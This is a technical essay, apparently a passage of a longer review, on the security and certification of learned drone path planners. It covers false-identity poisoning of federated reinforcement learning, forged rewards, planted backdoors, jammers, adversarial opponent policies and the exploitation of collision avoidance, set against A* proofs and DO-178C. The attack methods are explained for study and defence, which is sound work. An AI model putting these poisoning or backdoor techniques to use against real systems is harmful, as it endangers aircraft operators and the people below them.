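where wᵢ stands for the weights from drone i. All the drones start each round with the same weights, so the server could equally well average the changes they made, called updates, and add the average to the old weights. The server doesn't receive any flight data. That saves transmission and keeps the data private, but it also means the server can't check whether an update came from real training.

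With all three kinds of obstacle present, FED-UP's drones completed about 80% of their goals. Drones that trained separately but, like FED-UP's, replayed encounters with goals and obstacles more often completed about 60%. Drones that trained separately without the extra replay completed a little under 40%, judging by the improvement the paper reports. When towers were the only obstacles, all three methods did about equally well.

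Khalil and Rahman didn't test their system with a dishonest participant. They compared federated averaging with two other ways of combining the networks and chose it because it earned the highest average reward. The US patent on the system, *Federated deep reinforcement learning-assisted UAV trajectory planning against hostile defense system* (granted March 2026), adds a test in a robot simulator where moving people and office equipment stand in for air defences, but it doesn't report a test with dishonest participants either.

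### Averages, medians and false majorities

Suppose raising one of the policy's weights makes the drones better at avoiding towers, and ten honest drones each submit an update of +1. An attacker submits −3 under each of five false identities. The average is (10 − 15)/15 = −1/3, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. The median, the middle value when all 15 updates are sorted, is still +1.

| Honest updates | False updates | Average | Median |
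|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of +1 | Five of −3 | −0.33 | +1 |
| Ten of +1 | One of −25 | −1.36 | +1 |
| Ten of +1 | Eleven of −3 | −1.10 | −3 |
| Ten from −2 to +4, averaging +1 | Five of −2 | 0 | −0.5 |

A single participant can defeat averaging without false identities by submitting an arbitrarily large number. Using the median prevents this, but an attacker who controls a majority of the identities still decides the result, for example with eleven false identities against ten honest drones. If anyone can join the training under any number of names, an attacker can create enough identities to form that majority.

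The median can also fail when the false identities are a minority, if the honest drones' updates differ. In the last row of the table, the honest updates are −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 4. Their median is +1, but five false updates of −2 shift it to −0.5. None of the false updates lies outside the honest range, so a check for extreme values wouldn't find them. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* that honest updates differ more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary federated learning, because each participant learns in different surroundings.

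Another common rule, the trimmed mean, discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest updates and averages the rest. With five false updates of −3, discarding five from each end leaves only +1s, but discarding three leaves two −3s and seven +1s, and the average falls to 1/9. The designer therefore has to guess how many false participants there will be.

### Attacks on pooled policies

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tested these rules with 30 participants, 30% of them malicious. Their attack changes both the direction and the size of the combined update. On Lunar Lander, a simple simulated landing task, it lowered the reward under the median rule from 219.3 to −33.3. On a pole-balancing task, it also lowered the reward under FedPG-BR, a rule designed for reinforcement learning, from 500 to 101.4, or to 242.6 when the attacker knew only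 the malicious participants' updates.

The defence sorts participants into five groups by a fixed calculation on their identity numbers. Each group trains its own policy, and the system takes the action that most of the five policies choose. This brought the reward under FedPG-BR back to 500.

The defence has a proof, but it covers far fewer malicious participants than the experiment included. If all five policies agree on an action, two malicious participants can't change the vote because they can corrupt at most two of the groups. The experiment had nine, enough to reach every group. The defence's success must therefore have depended largely on the rule used inside each group, and it failed when the groups used plain averaging. The proof's limit also applies to identities rather than people, so one attacker with three false identities exceeds it.

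Many drone planners output continuous commands, which can't be put to a simple vote. For these, Fang and colleagues combine the commands with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. They prove that an attack can move the result by at most

2w(K − m) / (K − 2m)

where K is the number of groups, m is the number of malicious participants, and w is the largest distance between any group's command and the combined command before the attack. With five groups and two malicious participants, the limit is 6w. If the groups' commands originally lay within 0.2 of the combined one, the attack could still shift it by up to 1.2. That would be a large change for a planner like Hickling and colleagues', whose commands run from −1.5 to 1.5.

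A newer attack still lowers the reward in some tasks when participants are split into groups. In *When to Intervene?*, Zheng and Chen (2026) compromised ten of 30 participants, two in each of five groups. With the median rule inside each group, the reward on Lunar Lander fell by 176 points, compared with 434 points without groups. On the pole-balancing task, the reward fell by only 9 points with the same defence. Zheng and Chen trained each policy only three times, and in one setting the attacked policies scored 57 points higher than the clean ones, so the individual figures are uncertain.

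Zhang and colleagues' experiment is closer to a drone's task, because their policies control the speed of simulated cars on a highway and have to avoid collisions. They tested four rules for combining updates: averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, which keeps the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Without an attack, the cars avoided collisions 100% of the time under all four rules. Under two of the three attacks, the rate fell to between 7% and 15%. Under the third, it stayed at 100% with the trimmed mean but fell to between 9% and 14% with the other rules.

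A car that trained alone avoided collisions 89% of the time. Pooling updates raised that rate by about 11 percentage points when every participant was honest, but usually lowered it by more than 70 when someone wasn't. The attackers in this experiment knew every participant's updates and the server's rule, which is a worst case. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence, SecApp, which removes updates that differ from the majority and then averages those near a central update. They report that it outperformed existing defences across thirteen attacks, but false identities that formed the majority would defeat its first step.

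### Looking for updates that are too similar

*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes an experiment in which two false identities were enough to make a digit classifier label 1s as 7s. A defence called FoolsGold, from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), is meant to work against any number of false identities. It gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other. According to *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), the method assumes that false identities, because they share a goal, submit more similar updates than honest participants do.

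That assumption fails in the example above, where the ten honest updates of +1 are as similar to each other as the five false ones. Unlike the median, which works best when honest participants agree, FoolsGold works best when their updates differ. Drones of the same model training in the same simulator might produce updates too similar for FoolsGold to work well. FoolsGold was tested on classifiers of images, network records and product reviews, not on reinforcement learning policies.

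### False rewards from stolen identities

The closest experiment found on false identities and reinforcement learning is in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework in Internet of Vehicles* (Talpur and Gurusamy, 2021). The attacker corrupts the reward instead of the updates. In the simulation, 500 taxis follow routes recorded in San Francisco and use eight network services, such as driving assistance, that run on servers at six mobile base stations. A learning program decides which server runs each service. The vehicles report how long they wait for a response, and the program is rewarded for lowering the average reported delay.

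A compromised vehicle steals the identities of other vehicles, temporarily keeps them off the network, and reports delays of 3 to 9 milliseconds in their names. Suppose five vehicles use a service with an average delay limit of 20 milliseconds, and their true delays are 8, 8, 30, 30 and 30. The average is 21.2, so the service should move. If the attacker replaces each of the three long delays with 5, the average falls to 6.2 and the service stays where it is. Using the median instead wouldn't help, because most of the reports are false.

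Talpur and Gurusamy attacked between 10% and 50% of the vehicles, with five runs at each percentage. The program rearranged the services 87 times on average without an attack, but only once or twice with half the vehicles under attack. When the attacker chose vehicles at random, the delay for those vehicles rose by up to 30% for a few services. When the attacker chose only vehicles that used four particular services, their delay rose by up to 90%.

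A conventional optimisation algorithm chooses where the services go, and the neural network is only the critic. The false rewards made the critic rate a bad arrangement highly, so the algorithm did not search for a better one.

### A detector for false delays

A follow-up paper, *GFCL* (Talpur and Gurusamy, 2022), trained a network to predict each vehicle's next delays from recent ones. If a reported delay differs from the prediction by more than 10 milliseconds, the detector excludes the vehicle from the reward. Training the detector requires no examples of attacks.

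When 10% of the San Francisco vehicles were under attack, the detector's accuracy averaged 92% over ten rounds of training. A detector that flagged no vehicles would have scored 90%. The actual detector caught 72% of the attacked vehicles and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. When half the vehicles were under attack, its accuracy fell to 81% and it caught 66% of the attacked vehicles. If the flagged vehicles were removed from a group of 250 attacked and 250 honest ones, about 84 attacked and 237 honest vehicles would remain, so 26% of the remaining reports would be false.

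The detector's performance also varied from round to round. In data from Beijing with 10% of vehicles under attack, it caught 76% of them in the first round and none in the tenth. Talpur and Gurusamy don't report delays with the detector switched on, so it isn't clear how much of the lost performance it recovers. The detector learns by plain federated averaging between base stations, so a compromised base station could corrupt it too.

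### From road vehicles to drones

These experiments involve road vehicles and the placement of network services. The program doesn't steer anything, so a 90% longer delay doesn't indicate how often a drone would crash. But a program that gets its reward from other participants' reports can't distinguish good performance from false reports of it. A drone fleet would share this weakness if it kept learning in service from reported delays or near misses. Signed messages wouldn't protect it from an attacker who had stolen the signing keys along with the identities.

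FED-UP's drones get their rewards from a simulator that registers every collision, so a fake participant would have to corrupt the submitted weights rather than the rewards. If one operator runs all the simulated drones, no outsider takes part, and the operator still benefits from exploring in parallel. The danger arises when several operators train a policy together or when drones keep training after delivery.

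Researchers are already designing systems of this kind. In *AirFed* (2025), drones exchange network weights with their neighbours and give more influence to those with better reputations. In *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy*, Yang, Lyu and Jamalipour (2026) let competing drone companies train together through a satellite, which filters out faulty or malicious contributions. The companies' policies divide computing power and bandwidth between places on the ground but don't plan routes.

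An operator can also test a finished policy before any drone flies with it. A policy as badly damaged as those in the highway experiment would fail such a test, so the operator would lose training time rather than aircraft.

### Backdoors

A backdoor has no effect until the policy observes its trigger, so testing can miss it. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a runtime defence, lists several ways to plant one. BAFFLE poisons stored training data, and BadRL needs only a few poisoned samples. In BACKDOORL, the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent, which for a drone might be another aircraft's manoeuvre.

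*BLAST* (2025) describes an earlier attack that puts a backdoor in only one agent of a team. When a distance condition is met, that agent takes an action that makes the whole team fail. A drone could meet such a condition in ordinary flight, with nothing unusual in view.

Most of this research is in simulation, but Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, used printed patches to trigger a backdoor in a small wheeled robot. They report that it worked more consistently than earlier backdoors and left the robot's normal performance intact. A patch would probably be harder to use against a drone, for the same reasons that other printed patterns are.

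No one appears to have published a test of a backdoor planted in a drone planner through fake identities. The experiments with the median and the other rules measured reward or collisions, which a backdoor doesn't change until its trigger appears, so they don't show whether those rules would stop one. FoolsGold has been tested against backdoors, but only in classifiers.

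## Jammers and hostile drones that act in the world

A jammer or a hostile drone can make a flight fail even when all the planner's inputs are correct. *Resilient Path Planning for UAVs in Data Collection under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang and Gursoy, 2023) simulates a drone that must collect data from 5 to 10 ground sensors, avoid no-fly zones and two other drones, and reach its destination before a deadline. The jammer disrupts only the radio links to the sensors, so the drone always has its correct position.

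### How a jammer changes the best route

A link works if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else the receiver picks up. The measure is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR):

SINR = signal / (noise + interference)

In Wang and Gursoy's main tests, the drone collects data from a sensor only if the SINR is at least 3.5. Above that threshold, the data rate rises slowly, in proportion to log₂(1 + SINR).

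In their model, the power that a drone at a fixed height receives falls with the distance raised to the power α + 1, where α describes how quickly radio waves weaken and the extra 1 comes from the drone's antenna. With α = 2, doubling the distance divides the power by eight. Suppose a sensor 100 metres away delivers 8 units of power, the noise is 2 units, and the jammer is as strong as the sensor:

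| Distance from drone to jammer | Interference | SINR | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jammer | 0 | 4.00 | Works |
| 400 m | 0.125 | 3.76 | Works |
| 200 m | 1 | 2.67 | Fails |

On the far side of the sensor, 400 metres from the jammer, the drone can collect the data from 100 metres away. On the near side, 200 metres from the jammer, the signal would have to reach 3.5 × (2 + 1) = 10.5 units, so the drone would have to come within about 91 metres of the sensor. The best route therefore bends away from the jammer or passes closer to each sensor, and either change can make the flight take longer.

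### Training with a virtual jammer

The policy uses a dueling double deep Q-network (D3QN) to estimate the return Q for each velocity in a fixed list, then picks the velocity with the highest estimate. Its observation includes each sensor's position, signal strength and remaining data, but nothing about the jammer.

Without a jammer, the drone arrived on time and without a collision in 99.4% of 5,000 test flights. A fixed jammer that transmitted continuously lowered this success rate to between 84.8% and 97.2%, depending on its position. Almost all the failures were late arrivals. Wang and Gursoy attribute the delays partly to the detours needed to get closer to the sensors, and partly to poor choices by a policy trained without interference. The success rate doesn't measure data collection, but the drone still collected at least 96% of the data on its successful flights.

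A periodic jammer used the same total energy but transmitted more strongly for part of each minute and then fell silent. It did less harm because the drone could wait for the silence. The drone's success rate was 96.9% with one version of this jammer and 99.1% with the other, which had a stronger signal and a longer silence. More interference has no further effect on a link that has already fallen below the threshold.

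Wang and Gursoy tested two defences that change only the training. One places a virtual jammer in the simulator, at a position that need not match the real jammer's. The other raises the SINR threshold in training from 3.5 to 3.9, so the policy learns to fly as if it needed better links than it does. Against the continuous jammer, the virtual jammer restored the success rate to between 98.6% and 99.1%, and the higher threshold restored it to between 97.7% and 98.8%. Four of the five jammer positions in the test differed from the virtual jammer's, so the policy hadn't just memorised one location. But the jammer's strength was the same in training and testing.

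The success of the higher threshold is surprising. A link with an SINR of 3.9 stays above 3.5 only if the interference is below about 11% of the noise, and in the example above the interference is 50% of the noise at 200 metres. The policy may have learned to generally fly closer to sensors than it has to. That would waste time when there is no jammer, but Wang and Gursoy don't report how the defended policies perform without one.

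### A jammer that follows the drone

Wang and Gursoy then trained a flying jammer, also with D3QN, and rewarded it for lowering the drone's SINR and staying close. The jammer has access to the drone's position, the positions of the sensors that still have data, and the drone's own reports of signal quality. They describe this as a worst case.

They trained four jammers, one at each of two strengths against each of two drone policies. The policies had deadlines of 100 and 200 seconds and, without a jammer, success rates of 98.9% and 99.4% respectively. They then retrained the drone against each jammer. The share of data in the table is calculated from successful flights only.

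| Jammer | Original deadline | Success before retraining | Data collected | Success after retraining | Data collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 100 s | 0.7% | 13.8% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| Stronger | 200 s | 7.6% | 5.3% | 94.8% | 71.5% |
| Weaker | 100 s | 2.1% | 49.8% | 98.1% | 84.6% |
| Weaker | 200 s | 33.7% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 82.3% |

The paper concludes that the defences restore performance to nearly the level without a jammer. Against the flying jammer, this is true of how often the drones arrive but not of how much data they collect, since even the successful flights left 12 to 28% of the data behind.

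The comparison also favours the defence because Wang and Gursoy gave the retrained drone a looser deadline, and most failures before retraining were late arrivals. They also added the jammer's position to the drone's observation. In another test, the drone had to estimate that position whenever the jammer was out of sensor range, and it earned similar rewards.

The jammers didn't retrain after the drone changed its behaviour. Wang and Gursoy attribute part of the recovery to the jammer's failure to predict the new policy's movements, an advantage that might disappear if the jammer trained against that policy. Still, retraining the drone against a strong jammer also helped it against the others. The policy retrained against the stronger jammer in the second row succeeded in at least 94.8% of flights against all four jammers, while the success rate of the policy retrained against the weaker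 jammer in the last row fell to between 81.9% and 87.2% against the other three.

### Steering a drone through its collision avoidance

A hostile drone can also divert another drone by flying close to it. *Autonomous drone interception with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) trains an attacker to push a delivery drone into an interception zone. The delivery drone, which has no learned planner, flies towards its destination at a constant speed and follows the advice of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

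ACAS Xu looks up the collision risk in tables computed in advance, using the distance, direction, heading and speed of the other aircraft. It then advises a weak or strong turn left or right, or reports that the drone is clear of conflict. In the simulation, a strong turn changes the heading by about 17 degrees per step. When the system reports no conflict, the drone turns back towards its destination at up to the same rate.

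An attacker approaching from the right can cause the system to advise the drone to turn left, toward an interception zone on that side. The attacker then has to keep up with the drone, which returns to its course as soon as the danger has passed. Bertoin and colleagues trained three attackers with TD3, using random starting positions, and rewarded them for moving the drone steadily closer to the zone.

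| Attacker's top speed compared with the target's | Successful interceptions |
|---|---|
| 75% | Very few |
| 150% | 37% (34% in the paper's text) |
| 250% | 94% |

The rate for the middle attacker depends heavily on where it started. An attacker can reach the delivery area before the target if its own distance from that area is less than

R = (attacker's top speed / target's speed) × target's distance from the delivery area

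With the target 1,000 metres away, R is 1,500 metres for the medium-speed attacker and 2,500 metres for the fastest. Both almost always succeeded from inside this circle. The slowest attacker nearly always failed even from inside it, because the target outran it.

The simulation gives the attacker unrealistic agility. The target flies at 122 metres per second and the fastest attacker at up to 305, close to the speed of sound. The attacker can turn 90 degrees in a single step, which the equations imply lasts one second. At full speed, that turn would require an acceleration of almost 50 times gravity. The attacker also receives the target's latest avoidance advice, which a real attacker would have to infer from the target's movements. The target can't slow down, climb or land. The experiment shows that the avoidance rules can be exploited, but its success rates don't apply to real delivery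 drones.

In these flights, ACAS Xu turned the drone away from nearby traffic, as its designers intended. A test that counted only collisions could therefore rate a diverted flight as a success. Ordinary traffic would rarely reveal the problem either, because the other aircraft passes by and the drone resumes its route. Bertoin and colleagues cite an earlier method, adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely sequences of events leading to a near collision. It could still miss this attack, because in ordinary traffic an aircraft is very unlikely to follow a drone and repeatedly cut in on one side. The researchers propose using trained attackers in certification as well, and training the avoidance policy and the attacker against each other.

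### Opponents that win by confusing the victim

Training a policy against one opponent doesn't guarantee that it will be robust to a different one. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked policies that had learned to control simulated humanoid robots by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary trained blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues' blocker stopped it 86% of the time by lying on the ground in contorted positions, which made the runner fall over without being touched.

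The attack treats the victim as part of the environment. If the victim's policy π_v is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the transition rule

T_attacker(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), where a_v is drawn from π_v(s)

Here a is the attacker's action and a_v is the victim's. The attacker can then train with PPO just by playing games against the victim, without access to its weights. The attacker's training took less than 3% as many steps as the victim's.

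To check that the blocker's position was causing the falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then beat the strange blocker 99% of the time, although it lost more often to the ordinary one. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, and the attacker had to search for the particular behaviour that made it fail.

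Retraining the runner against the strange blocker cut that blocker's success rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new blocker that won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new blocker had to physically trip the runner, so the retraining seems to have removed the original confusion.

The attack was much less effective against four-legged robots, where the opponent's joint positions made up 15 of the victim's inputs instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that victims are more vulnerable when an opponent controls more of what they observe. A drone that receives only another drone's position and velocity has six inputs that the other drone controls, which may make it harder to confuse. An opponent can affect more inputs when the planner receives images.

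### Pursuit drones trained against each other

The closest drone tests found come from studies of how to train pursuers and evaders, not of attacks on finished planners. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained both roles over 13 generations in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*. In each generation, a policy trained against frozen opponents, much as Gleave and colleagues' attacker did.

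They compared three ways of choosing the opponents. Each method's score was the lower of its win rates as pursuer and as evader against the final policies of the other two. Training against only the latest opponent scored 0.27, drawing equally from all earlier opponents scored 0.40, and giving extra weight to the difficult ones scored 0.59. Policies trained against only the latest opponent tended to lose the ability to handle older ones.

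In simulation, the pursuer given extra practice against difficult opponents caught a hovering drone less often than the one trained against all opponents equally. This happened because the sampling rule grouped hovering with two kinds of moving target, so success against those reduced the practice against hovering. Treating hovering as a separate group fixed the problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, also found that concentrating on difficult learned opponents left their drones slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted ones. An attacker might therefore succeed with a simple manoeuvre.

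Sánchez Roncero and colleagues also tested their policies in 42 flights with two real quadcopters weighing about 40 grams each. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions. The pursuer from the best method caught learned evaders in 10 of 13 flights. In two of the other three, the pursuer flew out of the arena. The paper doesn't establish whether the evader's movements caused this.

An evader in this study earned no extra reward when its pursuer left the arena. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise doesn't reward either drone when the other fails, so that they don't learn to force crashes. This makes sense for training interceptors, but it discourages winning by making the opponent fail, as Gleave and colleagues' attackers did. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues didn't train a new opponent against their finished policies, so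 their results don't show how those policies would perform against a dedicated attacker.

### When every observation is true

A hostile act exploits a weakness in the planner, rather than just making the task harder, if another policy could have done better with the same aircraft and sensors. Retrained policies nearly always arrived on time under the same conditions as Wang and Gursoy's original policy, so their fixed jammer exploited a weakness in that policy. The runner's falls also came from its policy, since the runner won easily once it could no longer observe the blocker. The flying jammer's case is unclear because the retrained drone also had more time. Bertoin and colleagues didn't test another avoidance system, so their experiment doesn't show whether a better one could have kept the drone both safe and on course.

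A detector that looks for altered inputs would find none in these experiments, because nobody has altered the data. The jammed drone has accurate readings of each sensor's signal strength, and the delivery drone has the attacker's true position.

A program could instead check whether the observations lead to the expected results. In the SINR example, a signal of 8 units with 2 units of noise should give a working link. If no data arrives, something is interfering, even though both readings are correct. For the delivery drone, a monitor could raise an alarm when the same aircraft repeatedly makes the drone turn away from its destination. Neither paper tests such a check.

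The activations inside a policy's network may also reveal an attack. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a victim's activations during games against a normal opponent. Activations during games against the attacker were the least likely under that model, even though the attacker did not falsify the victim's observations. But in the humanoid sumo game, two other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those a random opponent produced. A detector built this way could raise false alarms whenever a drone met harmless traffic that flew differently from the traffic in its training.

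## Why classical path planners are easier to certify

Gleave and colleagues discovered the runner's weakness only by training an opponent to find it, and the retrained runner was still vulnerable to another opponent. Certification is an aviation authority's acceptance that a system meets its safety requirements, and it needs evidence about untested situations. For a classical planner such as A*, a proof a few sentences long provides some of that evidence.

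### Three proofs about A*

A* can search a finite grid in which every cell is either free or occupied and every move between neighbouring cells has a positive weight. It keeps a list of candidate cells, initially just the start. It repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest f = g + h and adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, recording which cell led to each. If it later finds a path to a cell with a lower total weight, it updates the record and puts the cell back on the list. It stops when it removes the goal from the list or when the list is empty.

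If the start cell is free, the path A* returns never enters an occupied cell. A* checks every cell before adding it to the list and leaves out the occupied ones, and the path consists only of cells that have been on the list. This holds for any map and any estimate h, even a badly wrong one.

A* also finds a path if one exists. The search must end, because a finite grid has a finite number of paths without loops, and a cell returns to the list only when A* finds a shorter path to it. If a free path exists, the list can't become empty before A* reaches the goal. An empty list would mean that A* had extended every cell it ever listed. It would have extended the start and so listed the second cell of the free path, then extended that cell and listed the third, and so on up to the goal. A* would then have taken the goal off the list and stopped with a path.

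The third proof shows that the path is the cheapest if h never overestimates the remaining cost. Let C* be the lowest possible cost, and assume that A* is about to return a path with a higher cost C. Let n be the first cell on a cheapest path that A* hasn't yet extended at its lowest cost. A* has extended the cell before n at its lowest cost, so n is on the list with the correct g(n). Therefore

f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ C* < C

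The goal has h = 0, so its f is C. A* always takes the candidate with the lowest f, so it would take n before the goal, which is again a contradiction.

Suppose the shortest path has length 10 and A* has also found one of length 12. If h never overestimates the remaining distance, a cell 4 along the shorter path has an f of at most 4 + 6 = 10, so A* extends it first. If h overestimates that distance as 9, the cell has f = 13 and A* may return the longer path, which still avoids every occupied cell.

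### What training offers in place of a proof

A learned planner has no line of code that forbids a collision. The requirement enters the training as a price. In Hickling and colleagues' reward function, reaching the goal earns 5 points and crashing costs 2. Imagine a shortcut on which the drone crashes 10% of the time, and a safe route that takes 20 steps longer. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring the smaller rewards, their values at the moment the shortcut ends are

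shortcut: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.3

safe route: 0.99²⁰ × 5 ≈ 4.1

A perfectly trained policy would take the shortcut. With a penalty of 100 for crashing, it would still accept a crash risk of up to about 0.9% to save those 20 steps. A larger penalty would lower this limit further, but no finite penalty would bring it to zero.

Training is also imperfect in practice. The usual algorithms adjust the weights until the policy does well in simulated flights, but no theorem guarantees that a deep network trained this way will do well in new situations. Hickling and colleagues' planner failed on 20% of its validation runs without the hand-written potential field, even though it was not under attack.

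| Requirement | A* on a grid | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid occupied cells | Proved for every map | Crashes cost reward, but nothing rules them out |
| Find a route if one exists | Proved for every finite map | Known only from test flights |
| Find the shortest route | Proved if h never overestimates | Training aims at the highest return and may miss it |
| Report that no route exists | The list runs empty | The policy always issues a command |
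| Answer in time | Slower on larger maps | The same number of calculations at every step |

The learned planner meets the last requirement better. A* can take a long time on a large, detailed map, while a network of fixed size takes about the same time for every decision.

The main obstacle to certifying a learned policy is the difficulty of predicting its commands for all the observations that nobody has tested, rather than randomness. A policy whose weights no longer change can return the same command every time it receives the same observation, although WG-114, the AI working group of the European avionics standards body EUROCAE, describes AI in avionics as fundamentally non-deterministic.

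### What DO-178C asks of software

The proofs cover the algorithm, but a programmer can still make a mistake in the code. The usual standard for evidence about airborne code is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It divides software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The more severe the effect, the more evidence the developer must provide.

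For level C and above, developers write requirements for the software, refine them into detailed ones, and link each detailed requirement to the code that fulfils it. The links also let a reviewer trace a line of code back to its requirement. Developers then derive tests from the requirements. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, these checks also cover invalid inputs, degraded sensor data and equipment failures.

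Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires every decision to go both ways, and level A requires them to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. In A*, one such decision might be

if the cell is free and the new path is cheaper, add the cell to the list

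Level A requires three tests of this line: a free cell with a better path, an occupied cell with a better path, and a free cell without one. The first two differ only in whether the cell is free, so together they show that an occupied cell stays off the list. If some code doesn't run during the tests, either a test is missing or the code does something that is not in the requirements.

The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, and in many networks replaces a negative sum with zero. A single depth image can run every line of this code, and it will usually exercise both outcomes of the test for a negative sum, because some neurons have positive sums and others negative ones. One image would then give the developer complete coverage of that code at level B. Replacing the trained weights with random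 numbers would probably leave the coverage just as complete, even though the drone would crash.

Counting each combination of active and inactive neurons as a separate branch would give the developer far too many branches to test, even for a layer of 48 neurons. The developer would still need a way to judge whether the command was right in each.

A developer also cannot link a requirement to an individual weight. A convolutional filter uses the same few weights across the whole image, so changing one alters the response to walls, branches and open sky together. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft machine learning standard by EUROCAE and the vehicle and aircraft standards body SAE International, describes a similar gap. The machine produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the system is supposed to do. The two organizations had already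 formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) described what a new standard would have to provide.

A developer can still test a learned planner against requirements, for example by showing it a wall on the left and checking that it turns right. But such a test provides less evidence about other situations than a test of A* does. A* checks every cell with the same line of code, so a test with one occupied cell is good evidence about the rest. A learned policy that passes with one depth image may fail with another that looks almost identical, as the attacks on depth images showed.

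### Thirty million hours without a failure

A developer who can't prove that a planner is safe could try to measure how often it fails. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, T must be long enough that a planner failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

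T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 3 × 10⁷ hours

That is about 3,400 years of flight, or 3.4 years for a thousand drones flying day and night. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to 4.7 × 10⁷ hours, and if the developer retrains the policy, the test must start over. For large airliners, the usual limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous failures and 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic ones.

The published tests of learned planners are far smaller. Wang and Gursoy's are among the largest, with 5,000 flights per setting. Their drone failed on 0.6% of flights without a jammer. Even if none had failed, 5,000 flights would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.06%.

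Simulation can supply the hours. Ten thousand simulated drones, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete 3 × 10⁷ hours in 30 hours. But this only measures the failure rate in simulation, so the developer must still show that the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause real failures, including rare ones that nobody has thought of.

No number of hours solves the problem of an adversary. The measured rate combines how often each condition occurs with how often the planner fails in it:

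λ = Σ (rate of condition i) × (probability of failure in condition i)

A particular pattern of reflections might make the planner crash every time, but occur by chance only once in 10⁸ hours. It would add 10⁻⁸ per hour to the failure rate, well within the limit, and a test of 3 × 10⁷ hours would have about a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who could produce the pattern on every half-hour flight would raise its rate to two per hour, 200 million times the rate at which it occurs by chance. Gleave and colleagues' runner showed the same effect on a small scale, since it almost never lost to opponents that moved at random but lost far more often to opponents trained to beat it.

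The proofs about A* hold for every map, including one that an attacker has chosen. A learned planner's failure rate is an average over conditions, and an attacker can choose conditions in which the planner fails more often.

### Where the classical proof stops

The proofs apply to a real flight only if the map and the drone's position are correct, so they don't protect a drone from false walls or a false GPS position. Designers allow for ordinary errors by enlarging the obstacles on the map. For a drone with a radius of 0.3 metres, a position error of up to 2 metres and a deviation from its path of up to 0.5 metres, each obstacle has to grow by 2.8 metres on every side. The proof then covers the real flight as long as the errors stay within those limits, which a spoofer can exceed by shifting the position by 20 metres. The enlarged obstacles also close any gap narrower than 5.6 metres, so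 A* may report that no route exists when the drone could have flown through.

The proof also assumes the map is fixed. If another aircraft moves into the path, the planner has to search again, and the drone needs room to stop in the meantime. A drone flying at 10 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop.

Other classical planners offer weaker guarantees. Grids become impractical when a planner must consider speed and tilt as well as position, because each extra quantity multiplies the number of cells. A sampling planner instead picks random points and joins those it can connect without a collision. It can check every connection for obstacles, so it largely keeps the first guarantee, but it loses the second. The chance of missing an existing path shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows, yet the planner can never report that no path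 exists. If it must place a sample in a doorway that makes up 0.1% of the space, it has a 37% chance of missing the doorway with 1,000 samples and 0.7% with 5,000.

A classical planner may also depend on learned perception. If a neural network estimates distances from camera images, an attack that hides an object from the network also removes it from the map, and A* can then plan a route through the object. Certification is still a problem in this design, but it is easier to state, because an engineer can measure the true distance to a wall and compare it with the network's estimate. For a planner trained by reinforcement learning to choose a turn rate from a depth image, no instrument can measure the correct output, because it depends on everything the drone will do afterwards.

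### The case for a narrow domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies on learning assurance, which means evidence that the developer chose suitable data, trained the model in a controlled way, and checked how it performs on cases outside the training data. EASA doesn't expect developers to explain individual weights. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that EASA takes this approach because requirements drive the development of ordinary software, while data drive the development of AI.

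The developer also declares an operational design domain, the exact range of conditions in which the system may work. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on EASA's latest concept paper, EASA treats this domain as a proxy for traceability. The developer can't trace a command to a rule, but can show that the system was operating within conditions it had been tested for.

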